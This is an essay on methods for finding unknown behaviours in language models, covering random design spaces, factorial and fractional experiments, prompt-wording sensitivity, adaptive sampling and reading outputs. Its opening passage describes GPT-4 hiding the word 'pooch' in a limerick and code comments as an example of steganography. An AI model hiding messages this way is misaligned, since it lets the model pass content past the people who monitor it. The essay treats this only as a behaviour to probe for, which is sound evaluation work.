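Researchers can also start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed and look for it in other situations. Holtzman and colleagues imagine finding that a new model can hide a message in a text (steganography) while it does another task. They would combine this ability with every task they already test instead of building a single benchmark for it. As an illustration, they had GPT-4 hide the word "pooch" in a limerick, whose five lines begin with the letters P, O, O, C and H, and in a short computer program, whose comments begin with the same letters. These examples needed a lot of selection by hand, so they do not show that GPT-4 could do this reliably.

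With 20 known behaviours and 50 tasks, this method gives 1,000 combinations to try, and an unexpected result in any of them is a reason to look closer. The method only covers behaviours that somebody has already noticed.

Benchmark scores can hint at an unknown behaviour but cannot identify it. If a model does well on a task in one domain and badly on the same task in another, Holtzman and colleagues take this as such a hint. Somebody then has to read the outputs to find out what the behaviour is. For instance, a model could hardly write a good summary without copying unfamiliar names from the article, but its score does not show that it copies them.

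A score can even reward the wrong behaviour. Image-captioning programs sometimes mentioned objects that were not in the picture, and standard metrics gave them credit because the invented phrases resembled the reference captions. In the SNLI benchmark, a system has to judge how a second sentence relates to a first, such as whether it follows from the first. Researchers found that a system could solve the task by reading only the second sentence. Holtzman and colleagues still want benchmarks for comparing results between laboratories.

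### Contexts drawn at random

The choice of where to look has so far depended on somebody's experience or expectations. Researchers can reduce this influence by listing the features in which contexts differ and drawing combinations of them at random. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach, called integrative experiment design, for the social and behavioural sciences.

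Almaatouq and colleagues start from a problem that the psychologist Allen Newell described in 1973, that experiments which each answer one small question do not combine into a broader understanding. Their main example is whether a group performs better than the same number of people working separately, on which results still conflict after a century of experiments. Researchers chose different tasks, rewards and time limits, often without recording why, and nobody can say how similar any two of the experiments are. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore propose defining a design space before running any experiments. Each feature of the context or the participants is a dimension, and every possible experiment is a point. Researchers sample points, run those experiments, form theories and test them on further points.

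For a language model, a small design space might consist of 40 tasks, 10 languages, 5 user moods, 4 conversation lengths and 3 sets of tools, which makes 24,000 contexts. A random draw of 800 covers one in thirty of these, but it includes each language about 80 times and each mood about 160 times, in many combinations with the other factors.

In 2018, Baribault and colleagues had already proposed randomising many features of an experiment at once. They demonstrated this by repeating a study of subliminal priming, the influence of stimuli that people do not consciously notice. Feest and Devezer point out that Baribault and colleagues randomise to test whether a known claim is robust, while Almaatouq and colleagues map the space of possible experiments to develop theories.

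Choosing situations at random can correct for researchers' tendency to pick ones that support their views. According to a reader of a statistics blog, economists once disagreed about whether the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution for games between rational players, predicts what people do. There are so many possible games that both sides could keep running experiments on ones that supported their position. This led to the idea of testing the prediction on randomly selected games.

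Random choice can miss behaviours too, because it covers only the dimensions that somebody has listed. If the list leaves out spelling errors, no number of draws will show their effect. Random choice also gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so we cannot use a rate measured across the design space to estimate how often users will meet the behaviour.

### Does random choice lead to better theories?

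Choosing experiments at random may seem wasteful when you already have an idea of how a system works. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists to compare random choice with other strategies. Their paper, *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026.

In the preprint, each simulated world is a cloud of points with 20 or 100 dimensions and 2, 10 or 30 clusters. The points are like members of an alien species, with height, brain size and memory as three of the dimensions. To run an experiment, a simulated scientist, or agent, fixes the value of one dimension, such as height. It then receives a random alien of about that height and records all or half of the alien's other values.

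An agent's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into 3 or 6 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. With so few numbers, the network can succeed only if it learns regularities, for example that tall aliens are usually heavy. A theory's error is the average squared difference between the observations and their reconstructions. Groups of 5 or 10 agents share data or theories in one of seven ways until they have made 300 observations in total.

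The agents differ in how they choose the next experiment. A confirming agent picks an earlier observation that its theory reconstructs well and sets one dimension close to its value in that observation. A falsifying agent does the same with an observation that its theory reconstructs badly, and a disagreement-seeking agent uses one on which its theory and another agent's differ. There are also two hybrids. A novelty-seeking agent considers 500 possible experiments and picks the one furthest from everything it has seen. A random agent is equally likely to choose any dimension and any value. All the other agents begin with 10 random observations and then choose at random 10% of the time.

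Dubova and colleagues scored each theory twice, once on the data the agents had collected and once on 10,000 points from the whole world. Real scientists could see only the score on their own data. The table gives the average errors from 9,060 simulations, relative to random choice and adjusted for the other settings. Positive numbers mean a larger error.

| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the whole world |
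|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

The confirming agents' theories looked the best to the agents themselves but were the least accurate. Falsification, which many scientists regard as the safeguard against such errors, also did much worse than random choice. All the agents guided by theories kept returning to places near their earlier observations, and their data became less varied over time and easier to compress. The novelty-seeking agents collected varied data, but too much of it came from sparsely populated parts of the world.

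The problem was mainly which data the agents had collected, rather than ordinary overfitting, in which a theory follows the accidents of its data too closely. Dubova and colleagues found that when a group's theories fitted its own data better, they also tended to fit the world better (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.35).

Two further experiments tested conditions that might favour the other strategies. In 4,191 simulations, novelty-seeking agents began after a single random observation, when variety might be most useful. They never did better than random agents, and after 60 observations their theories were on average significantly worse. In another 8,906 simulations, each agent first trained its theory on 10, 50 or 100 random observations, so that the theory could sensibly guide its later choices. The ranking of the strategies did not change.

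Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with more realistic worlds. Dubova co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. They replaced the clouds of points with four established models of human cognition, and the autoencoders with logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting choices. In each of 400 simulations, a program chose ten new experimental conditions in each of 50 rounds. Falsification was worse than random choice for three of the cognitive models but better for the fourth, a model of how people choose between gambles. Choosing conditions on which two statistical models disagreed was worse than random choice for all four, and choosing novel conditions was not significantly different from random choice for any of them.

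Musslick and colleagues also attribute the success of random choice to more varied data, but their results only partly support this. Choosing the conditions where the current model was least certain produced some of the least varied data, yet for three of the four cognitive models, this strategy's error did not differ significantly from that of random choice. They also cite a correlation of 0.51 between variety and final error. It is reported as positive, which would mean that more varied data went with larger errors. However, the correlation pools four cognitive models that differ greatly in both variety and error, so it is weak evidence about the strategies.

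### What the critics question

The main objection to choosing experiments at random is that researchers must first define the space they choose from. The blogger Jessica, in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that this definition is a kind of theory about what matters. She also doubts that people can choose at random without unconscious preferences, and wonders whether they would learn as much without hunches that can turn out wrong. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably impossible, as are perfect attempts at falsification.

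Some readers of the post objected to the simulation itself. One argued that it models science as estimating a fixed distribution with known dimensions, when finding the relevant dimensions is a large part of the work. The same reader thought it misrepresents falsification, because the simulated agents only search near their theory's past failures. A scientist who wants to refute a theory works out what it forbids and looks there, which may be far from any earlier observation. This objection seems right, and it means the result counts against a simple version of falsification. Another reader objected that scientists want useful theories and would accept some inaccuracy about things that do not matter.

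Dubova answered that scientists and philosophers had defended theory-guided strategies only with verbal arguments. She and her co-authors had expected falsification and disagreement to perform best, and when they didn't, ran many more simulations to find out what had gone wrong. According to the preprint, targeted sampling can still be faster when the researcher's prior knowledge is accurate. Measuring only 16-year-olds would be a quick way to estimate average height if they happened to be almost exactly average, but the estimate would be wrong if they weren't. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

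Some of the objections carry less weight for language models. Once researchers have defined a design space, they can test nearly any point in it at a similar cost, which is rarely possible with people. The model also stays the same during the study unless the developer updates it. But Dubova and colleagues judged theories by their average error over the whole simulated world, which suits a researcher who wants to describe a model's behaviour in general. Someone looking for one rare and dangerous behaviour might do better to search near earlier failures, which the simulation did not test.

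As a compromise, Jessica suggests defining the space more explicitly and sampling it somewhat more representatively. Her example comes from research on overconfidence, where people are asked whether Rome or New York lies further south. Many wrongly answer Rome because it is warmer. If psychologists use mostly questions like this one, people will look more overconfident than they are. Drawing pairs at random from all the world's large cities would be fairer. The choice of cities would still depend on a theory, but the researcher would no longer be picking the pairs that people tend to get wrong.

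### Dividing a budget between breadth and depth

Because a model's answers vary, researchers also have to decide how often to repeat each context. Suppose they can afford to read 1,000 outputs. An unknown behaviour occurs in 2% of contexts, and there in 30% of outputs. With *k* randomly chosen contexts and *m* outputs from each, the chance of seeing it at least once is

*1 − [1 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.7^m)]^k*

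| Contexts | Outputs from each | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 50 | 33% |

Using as many contexts as possible gives the best chance of finding the behaviour. But a single odd output does not show whether the model often responds to that context in this way or did so only once, so it makes sense to work in two stages. If the researchers read one output from each of 800 contexts, they still have a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour, and will see it about five times on average. They can then use the remaining 200 outputs to repeat five suspicious contexts 40 times each. If the true rate in a context is 30%, the estimate will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the odd output was a fluke that occurs 1% of the time, 40 repeats will probably produce it once or not at all. The researchers should exclude the original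 odd output from the estimate, because they selected it for being odd.

The calculation assumes that the researchers sample the right kind of context and recognise the behaviour when they see it. If they divide the 800 contexts equally among the five ways of choosing them, each gets 160. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of the contexts from only one of these sources then has a 62% chance of turning up. That chance would be 99% if all 800 contexts came from that source, and zero if they all came from another. Before anyone knows what a new model does, an equal division is a reasonable start, and the researchers can shift the budget once one source produces more leads than the others.

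## How should the inputs be varied?

When a sample of contexts has turned up an odd reply, the simplest way to look for its cause is to compare a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one feature. Linguists test language models this way. If a model assigns a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" than to "The keys is on the table", the verb must account for the difference, because the sentences are otherwise identical. An experimenter can likewise submit a prompt with and without one instruction, keeping every other word the same.

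It is hard to change only one feature of a longer text. *AfriSyCo* (2026) took questions in African languages that a model had answered correctly and then confronted it with a wrong answer. One message presented the wrong answer as correct. Another reported that a previous answer had suggested it and asked the model to check for itself. Any difference in the model's responses could come from the assertive tone of the first message, or from the second's mention of a previous answer or its request to check. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which the request to check was a separate factor. To control the wording this closely, they wrote the follow-up messages in English, which made the conversations less natural.

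Even a clean minimal pair shows a feature's effect in only one context. To study several features, experimenters often start from a baseline, change one feature, put it back and change the next. This method misses interactions between features, which Box (1989) illustrates in *Do Interactions Matter?* with an experiment in rabbit breeding. An empty hutch produces no baby rabbits, and neither does a hutch with only a doe or only a buck. An experimenter who stops there, without trying a doe and a buck together, will wrongly conclude that neither has an effect.

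Box also describes a real case from SKF, a manufacturer of bearings. Engineers there tested all eight combinations of two heat treatments, two shapes of the outer ring and two cage designs. The cage mattered little, contrary to what people in the trade had believed. Changing the other two factors together made the bearings last five times as long. Companies had made such bearings for decades without finding this out. Box thinks this was probably because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

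### Three factors in eight conditions

Suppose that a model's odd replies depend on two factors in the same way. The experimenter can include or leave out a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), write in English or French, and make the conversation short or long. The true rates of odd replies, which the experimenter doesn't know, are these:

| System prompt | Conversation | English | French |
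|---|---|---|---|
| no | short | 5% | 5% |
| no | long | 5% | 5% |
| yes | short | 5% | 5% |
| yes | long | 45% | 45% |

Someone who starts from a short English conversation without a system prompt and changes one factor at a time will test four conditions and find about 5% in all of them. With 100 outputs per condition, each rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and each difference from the baseline has one of 3.1. More outputs would only measure the same 5% more precisely. Other baselines would have led to other conclusions:

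| Baseline | Changing the system prompt | Changing the length | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no prompt, short | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% | neither matters |
| prompt, short | 5% → 5% | 5% → 45% | only length matters |
| no prompt, long | 5% → 45% | 5% → 5% | only the prompt matters |
| prompt, long | 45% → 5% | 45% → 5% | both matter |

A full factorial design tests all eight conditions. The main effect of a factor is the average rate in the four conditions with one value of the factor, minus the average in the other four. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) calculates the interaction of two factors as half the difference between the effect of one when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent.

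| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | (5 + 5 + 45 + 45)/4 − (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 | 20 points |
| Length | (5 + 5 + 45 + 45)/4 − (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 | 20 points |
| Language | (5 + 5 + 5 + 45)/4 − (5 + 5 + 5 + 45)/4 | 0 |
| Prompt and length together | (40 − 0)/2 | 20 points |

All interactions involving language are zero. With 100 outputs per condition, or 800 in total, a rate of 45% has a standard error of 5.0 points, and each effect in the table has a standard error of 2.2 points. Box and Hunter give the variance of an effect as 4σ²/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations and σ² is the variance of a single observation. Here σ² averages 0.0975 over the eight conditions, and the square root of 4 × 0.0975/800 is 0.022. The estimates are this precise because each uses all 800 outputs. If the rate were 5% everywhere, the standard error of each effect would be 1.5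 points, compared with 2.2 points if the 800 outputs were spread over the four one-at-a-time conditions.

The main effects need careful interpretation. The system prompt's 20-point effect is the average of a 40-point increase in the rate in long conversations and no increase in short ones. When an interaction is this large, reporting the two cases separately is clearer. If the experimenter pools the two languages, the 40-point increase has a standard error of 3.8 points.

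A factor's effect can even change direction when another factor changes. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), researchers gave five models prompts in English or Norwegian and had them answer in either language. After an English prompt, answers averaged 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian. After a Norwegian prompt, they averaged 268 words in English and 345 in Norwegian. Averaged over both prompt languages, English answers were 74 words longer, which doesn't match the result for either prompt language. The paper's reported "main effects", −159.7 words for a Norwegian prompt and −224.3 for a Norwegian answer, are differences from the all-English condition, the same quantities that varying one factor at a time would have measured.

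Definitions of an interaction differ as well. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) define it as the gap between the actual result and the sum of the separate effects, which would be 40 points in the example above. They gave five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the same 164 programming problems with 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no extra instructions. Adding up the separate effects of a JSON format, an expert persona and a moderately urgent tone gives a prediction of 85.4% for all three together, but the model solved 73.2%. Its results fell short of the prediction for all eight combinations of three instructions, by 3.0 to 12.2 points. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern.

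This result is weaker than it looks. With all three instructions the model did about as well as with none, so combining them cancelled a gain but did no real damage. All eight predictions also rely on the same baseline, which Jadhav and colleagues measured once, with one answer per problem. Each prediction is the baseline score plus three changes measured from it, so if the baseline came out 4 points too low by chance, every prediction would be 8 points too high. The paper's significance tests compare pairs of conditions and do not test the interaction. Hahn (1984), in *Experimental Design in the Complex World*, advises experimenters to include a baseline condition and to repeat at least a few runs in full, which would have helped here.

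### Designs for many factors

Seven yes-or-no factors give 128 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen part of them. In the example above, an experimenter could halve the work like this:

| System prompt | Conversation | Language | Odd replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | short | French | 5% |
| yes | short | English | 5% |
| no | long | English | 5% |
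| yes | long | French | 45% |

The effects of the prompt and of length still come out at 20 points each, but French now also seems to raise the rate by 20 points. The design confounds the effect of language with the interaction of prompt and length, so the two cannot be separated without testing the other four conditions. In those conditions, French seems to lower the rate by 20 points. The average of the two estimates gives the true effect of language, which is zero, and half their difference gives the interaction, which is 20 points. Box and Hunter recommend fractional designs for experiments in stages partly because a later fraction can resolve ambiguities left by an earlier one.

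A two-level fractional factorial design can test up to seven factors in eight runs. It separates the seven main effects from one another, but confounds each with three of the 21 two-factor interactions. With 16 runs, an experimenter can separate the main effects from these interactions, though not the interactions from one another. Such designs are useful for screening, when many factors might matter but only a few do. For example, a 32-run design for 16 factors can include every combination of settings for any three of them, so it works whichever three turn out to be important.

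Saving so many runs requires assuming that the omitted interactions are small. Box and Hunter think this is reasonable when the response changes smoothly with a quantity, or when the versions of a factor are similar. Neither condition is certain to hold for text. The saving is also worth less with a language model, because a new prompt costs little more than repeating an old one, whereas Hahn describes turbine fuel tests in which one run cost more than $10,000. With 1,024 outputs, an experimenter can run 8 conditions 128 times each or all 128 conditions 8 times each. Both plans estimate the main effects about equally precisely, but the second doesn't confound any effects with each other. Running only a fraction of the conditions makes more sense when each one requires a separately fine-tuned model.

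Fractional designs can also make mistakes harder to notice. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, asked 54 engineers to adjust seven factors in a simulated catapult. They had secretly swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. Half of the engineers changed one factor at a time and kept each change that helped, and 14 of these 27 noticed the mistake. Only one of the other 27, who used an eight-run fractional design, noticed it. Any two runs of that design differ in four factors, so it is hard to predict how the result should change between them. The study covers one simulation and one kind of mistake, but a script that attaches the wrong system prompt would be just as easy to overlook. Savoie and Frey recommend adding a few comparisons simple enough to predict, and minimal pairs work well for this.

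Some factors have a numerical scale, such as the length of the conversation, the share of misspelled words, or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Testing only two values of each may miss what happens in between. A Latin hypercube spreads a few points over the whole range. For 20 points, the experimenter divides each factor's range into 20 intervals and places the points so that every interval of every factor contains exactly one. Three factors then need 20 conditions, while a complete grid would need 8,000. Languages and tones of voice can't be divided into intervals, so the best equivalent is to use each value equally often.

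The statistician Max Morris proposed another screening method in 1991, for computer simulations with many inputs. The experimenter starts from a random combination, changes every factor once, one after another, and then does the same from other random starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect:

*EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_i, …, x_k)] / Δ*

Here *f* is the result, *x_i* is the factor that changes, and Δ is the size of the step. A factor whose effects are large on average matters, and one whose effects vary a lot either interacts with other factors or acts nonlinearly. In the system prompt example, the effect of length is 0 from half of the starting points and 40 from the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 20. The effect of language is always 0.

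With 20 factors and 10 starting points, Morris's method needs 210 conditions. It suits text because a step can be adding or removing an instruction, which requires no scale. But Morris designed it for simulations that always return the same result for the same input. A language model's outputs vary, so each condition needs enough outputs that this noise isn't mistaken for an interaction.

All these methods require a list of factors, but reverse correlation, which vision researchers use, depends much less on having one. In 2003 the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed people images of random noise and told them that half contained the letter S. They then averaged the images in which a person had reported an S and subtracted the average of the rest. The result looked like an S, although no image had contained one, so it revealed what the person was looking for.

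Random letters are nearly always gibberish, so with a language model it works better to randomise larger pieces, for instance by keeping each sentence of a long system prompt with a probability of one half. The experimenter then compares how often each sentence occurs before odd and before ordinary replies. The 800 outputs in the example can illustrate this comparison. About 120 of them would be odd, and 83% of these would come from conditions with the system prompt, against 44% of the ordinary ones. Conditions with French would account for half of each group. The method needs many outputs, and because it compares one piece at a time, it misses a behaviour that occurs when exactly one of two sentences is present. Finding such a behaviour requires comparing pairs of sentences too.

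### Wording as a factor

So far "the system prompt" has been a single text, but the same instructions can be written in many ways. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording and varied only separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tested models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, with ten random formats per task. The accuracy of the best and worst formats differed by a median of 7.5 points and by as much as 76. On one task, removing two colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

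The format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least as much in another. When Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about 33% of cases, as expected if the three formats' accuracies were in random order. This weakens the case for fractional designs, which rely on some smoothness.

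These results are now dated. They are also hard to compare across studies, because the gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tried. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as highly sensitive to their prompts, but the largest differences it lists come from the LLaMA-2 generation. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions reduced accuracy by 6 to 10 points in two small models with about 7 billion parameters each.

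Experiments with newer models give mixed results. *PILAPS* (2026) tested how well eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, understand what a speaker implies. Switching among three ways of prompting had no detectable overall effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.81), but this is an average, so gains for one model could hide losses for another. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording the tool-use instructions changed a system's accuracy in time-series analysis by at most 1.95 points, in no consistent direction.

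The wording mattered much more in *AlienBench* (2026), where models invent creatures for another planet and receive scores for the creatures' novelty. The researchers wrote six versions of the prompt with different words for the task, the creature and the planet. They avoided words like "extraterrestrial", which might themselves suggest that the creature should be strange. Across the 15 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between the models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so the models' ranking depended partly on the wording. One model scored 5.16 with the original prompt and up to 7.97 with another.

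Wording may matter more when a task leaves the model more freedom, but three studies with different models and measures are not enough to establish that. A model's behaviour can also change while its accuracy stays the same. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), a prompt that drew attention to certain evidence could change which evidence a model selected without improving its verdict on the claim. A stable benchmark score is therefore not a good reason to stop varying the prompt.

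### Repeating prompts as well as outputs

Repeated sampling of the same input reduces the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the error that comes from having picked one particular wording. With *k* wordings drawn at random and *m* outputs from each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

*σ_w²/k + σ_o²/(km)*

where *σ_w²* is the variance of the true rate between wordings and *σ_o²* the average variance of a single output for a given wording. Suppose that odd replies occur at 20% on average and that the rate differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The same 1,000 outputs can then be worth very different amounts:

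| Wordings | Outputs from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

An experimenter who tests a single wording and treats the 1,000 outputs as independent will report a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is correct for this wording but about eight times too small for a claim about the instruction in general. Psychologists are familiar with this mistake from experiments on people. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised colleagues who tested a few words on many participants and drew conclusions about language as a whole.

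When comparing two conditions, it helps to use the same set of wordings in both, so that differences between the wordings largely cancel out. *AfriSyCo* repeated its factorial experiment with three families of prompts, fixed beforehand, and averaged the effects over all three. The paper notes that its margin of error does not cover untested wordings. Three families are enough to show that an effect doesn't depend on one phrase, but too few to estimate how much the effect varies with wording.

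Whether people or another language model write the new wordings, somebody has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If "invent an animal" and "invent a being" produce different creatures, the model may be responding to a difference in meaning. An experimenter measuring sensitivity to wording should leave such a pair out, but if the aim is to find regularities, the difference may be one.

### Choosing the next input from the results

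An adaptive design uses the results so far to choose the next input. The engineers who kept each helpful change to their catapult used one. Hahn observes that exploratory researchers often work this way anyway, changing direction after almost every run, and that a formal statistical design is often premature at that stage. For larger experiments he recommends working in stages and quotes a rule that the first design should use no more than a quarter of the budget. He also had baseline conditions repeated in each stage. In one chemical experiment the repeats gave different results the second time, probably because of a new batch of material. With a language model, repeating the baseline conditions could reveal that the developer had updated the model between stages.

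Sclar and colleagues automated the choice of which format to test next in order to find the best and worst of 320 prompt formats. Their program estimates each format's accuracy and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. In every round, it draws a plausible accuracy for each format, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 more questions, and updates the estimate. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, uses most of the questions on promising formats but still tests uncertain ones. Half of the questions go to the search for the best format and half to the search for the worst. With 51,200 answers per task, the program estimated the gap between the best and worst formats to within 1 point of its true value, while dividing the answers equally among all formats came within 4. The program does not assume that similar formats give similar results, which suits this problem because accuracy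 changed unevenly from one format to the next.

Choosing inputs based on earlier results makes a search faster but biases its estimates. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 prompts, takes 40 outputs from each and follows up the prompt with the most odd replies. If the true rate of odd replies is 5% for every prompt, the chosen prompt will show about 12% on average, because the experimenter chose it for a count that was high by chance. Pooling the first 40 outputs with later ones would carry part of this error into the final estimate.

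Inputs that the experimenter abandons early tend to look less interesting than they are. For example, if a prompt produces odd replies half the time, and the experimenter draws a second output only when the first is odd, the recorded rate will average 37.5% instead of 50%. Half the time the first reply is ordinary, and the recorded rate is 0%. In the other half, the second output makes the rate 100% or 50%, which averages 75%. The estimate is too low on average because sampling stops after an ordinary first reply, before further outputs can raise the rate, but continues after an odd one, when a second output can lower it.

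As with a single odd output, the simplest remedy is to leave the search results out of the estimate and use a number of fresh outputs fixed in advance. Sclar and colleagues did something similar when they compared search methods, using all the data to score the formats each method had chosen. If new outputs are too expensive, the program can record how likely it was to choose each input in every round. The experimenter can then remove the bias by giving more weight to outputs from inputs the program was unlikely to choose, as long as no input's chance falls to zero.

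## How are regularities found in the outputs?

The experimenter in the last section counted odd replies, which requires knowing what makes a reply odd. With a new model, researchers usually have to learn this from the outputs, and the simplest way to start is to read them.

### Reading and sorting

It helps to read some transcripts drawn at random and others picked because they look promising, such as the longest ones or those where the model failed a task. Only the random ones can show how common a pattern is, so the reader should keep the two sets apart. It also helps to compare the outputs with an older model's answers to the same prompts, because the reader may otherwise mistake a trait of all language models for a peculiarity of the new one.

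The reader first describes anything unexpected in a few plain words and copies the passage, then later groups these notes into categories. Suppose the notes on 200 transcripts include "apologises although nothing went wrong", "says sorry before answering" and "apologises after the user corrects it". The reader might put all three under "apologies", then see that the last is an ordinary response to a correction and limit the category to apologies without a preceding error. After such a change, the reader has to recheck the transcripts labelled under the old definition. A second person can then label some of the same transcripts using only the written definitions. If the two often disagree, the definitions are too vague for anyone else to use.

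A rule from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good can help a reader decide when to stop reading transcripts. If each transcript gets one label, the number of labels that occur exactly once, divided by the number of transcripts, estimates the chance that the next transcript will need a new label. With 12 such labels among 200 random transcripts, the chance is about 6%. With only one, it is about 0.5%, and more transcripts of the same kind will seldom add a new label.

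### What averages hide

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, warn against relying on summary scores too early. They are writing about research on the insides of neural networks, but their argument also applies to scoring every output and comparing averages, which is faster than reading the outputs.

Their first example is Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In every set, *x* averages 9, *y* averages 7.5 and the correlation between them is about 0.82. On a graph, one set is an ordinary scatter around a line and another is a smooth curve. A third is a straight line with one stray point, and in the last all points but one have the same *x*. An average can also hide how a model behaves. A model that always writes about 200 words has the same average response length as one that writes 50 words to half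 of its users and 350 to the rest.

Mature fields can rely on such numbers because their researchers know what the numbers mean and have only a few theories to choose between. For example, physicists may need only a single measurement of gravitational waves to choose between general relativity and one rival. But such a measurement gives little help in finding the theories to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed every source of the Sun's energy they could think of would have left out nuclear reactions.

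Olah and Jermyn think that some interpretability papers define a metric for a property and measure it carefully, with error bars, without establishing that it tracks the property. In their own work on training sparse autoencoders, a technique called tanh regularisation looked promising in the summary statistics, and they discovered the problem with it only when they inspected individual features.

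They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself by reading. As a safeguard, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the measurement could have produced it. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what. Robert Hooke needed no significance test when he saw cells under his microscope in the seventeenth century, because a flawed lens can distort an image but can't produce rows of small compartments. His finding would be just as valid if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

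Saliency maps, which Olah and Jermyn give as a counterexample, show why detail is not enough. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Given a photograph of a dog, some methods produce an outline of the dog too crisp to be noise, but the outline was already in the photograph, so the map may reveal little about the network. One way to test this is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again, since an outline that still appears must come from the photograph.

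The same problem affects nearly everything a language model writes. Almost any reply is too orderly to be noise, but the order may come from the prompt or be common to all written English. A flawless sonnet reveals little about a model's tendencies if the user asked for a sonnet. Detail alone is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need comparisons, such as giving the same prompt to another model. The spiritual themes that the two copies of Claude kept turning to are a better candidate for a signal of structure, because their instructions didn't call for them.

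### How much does a rule explain?

A reader who suspects a regularity can measure how much it explains by using mutual information, as Holtzman and colleagues define it for a model's whole output. Nobody can compute it for the whole output in practice, but the same formula works for a single feature, such as whether a reply contains an apology. The information a rule gives about one feature is a lower limit on the information it gives about the whole output.

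Suppose that half of all replies contain an apology. The uncertainty is then 1 bit, as with a fair coin. A rule predicts from the prompt whether there will be an apology and is right 90% of the time, with equally many errors in both directions. The uncertainty that remains is

*−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits*

so the rule supplies 0.53 bits. Being right nine times out of ten removes only about half of the uncertainty. For a rare feature, accuracy is even less informative. If 5% of replies contain an apology, the rule "there is never an apology" is 95% accurate and supplies no information at all.

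Holtzman and colleagues also want rules to be short. Otherwise, for a model without randomness, the best rule would be a copy of the model, which predicts everything and explains nothing. They therefore look for the behaviour *B* that minimises

*|C(B)| + α H(M(X, R) | B(X))*

Here *|C(B)|* is the number of bits needed to write the rule in some fixed code, and the second term is the remaining uncertainty multiplied by a weight α. We can think of α as the number of outputs the rule has to cover.

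The example with the system prompt shows how this works. Odd replies occurred at a rate of 45% in long conversations with a system prompt and 5% everywhere else. If all eight conditions are equally common, the uncertainty about whether a reply is odd is 0.61 bits, and three possible rules reduce it as follows:

| What the rule takes into account | Information per output |
|---|---|
| system prompt | 0.061 bits |
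| system prompt and length | 0.147 bits |
| system prompt, length and language | 0.147 bits |

If adding the condition about length takes 20 bits, it saves more than that after about 230 outputs. Adding the language never saves as many bits as it takes. The length of a rule also depends on the concepts available for stating it, such as Ampère's "left of the current".

The measure gives little weight to rare outputs, even dangerous ones. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 outputs, a rule that perfectly predicts when this happens provides only about 0.0015 bits per output, a hundredth of what the best rule in the table provides. Researchers who care about such replies need some other basis for deciding to look for them.

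### Asking a language model for the differences

100,000 replies are too many for a person to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for regularities. The usual task is to describe how two sets of texts differ, such as the replies of two models.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 samples from two sets of text and had it complete a sentence about how the sets differed. A second model then checked how often each proposed description was true on more samples. They tested this on 54 tasks that had human descriptions. A medium-sized GPT-3 produced a description similar to the human one 7% of the time. Adding the check and further training for the task raised this to 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%.

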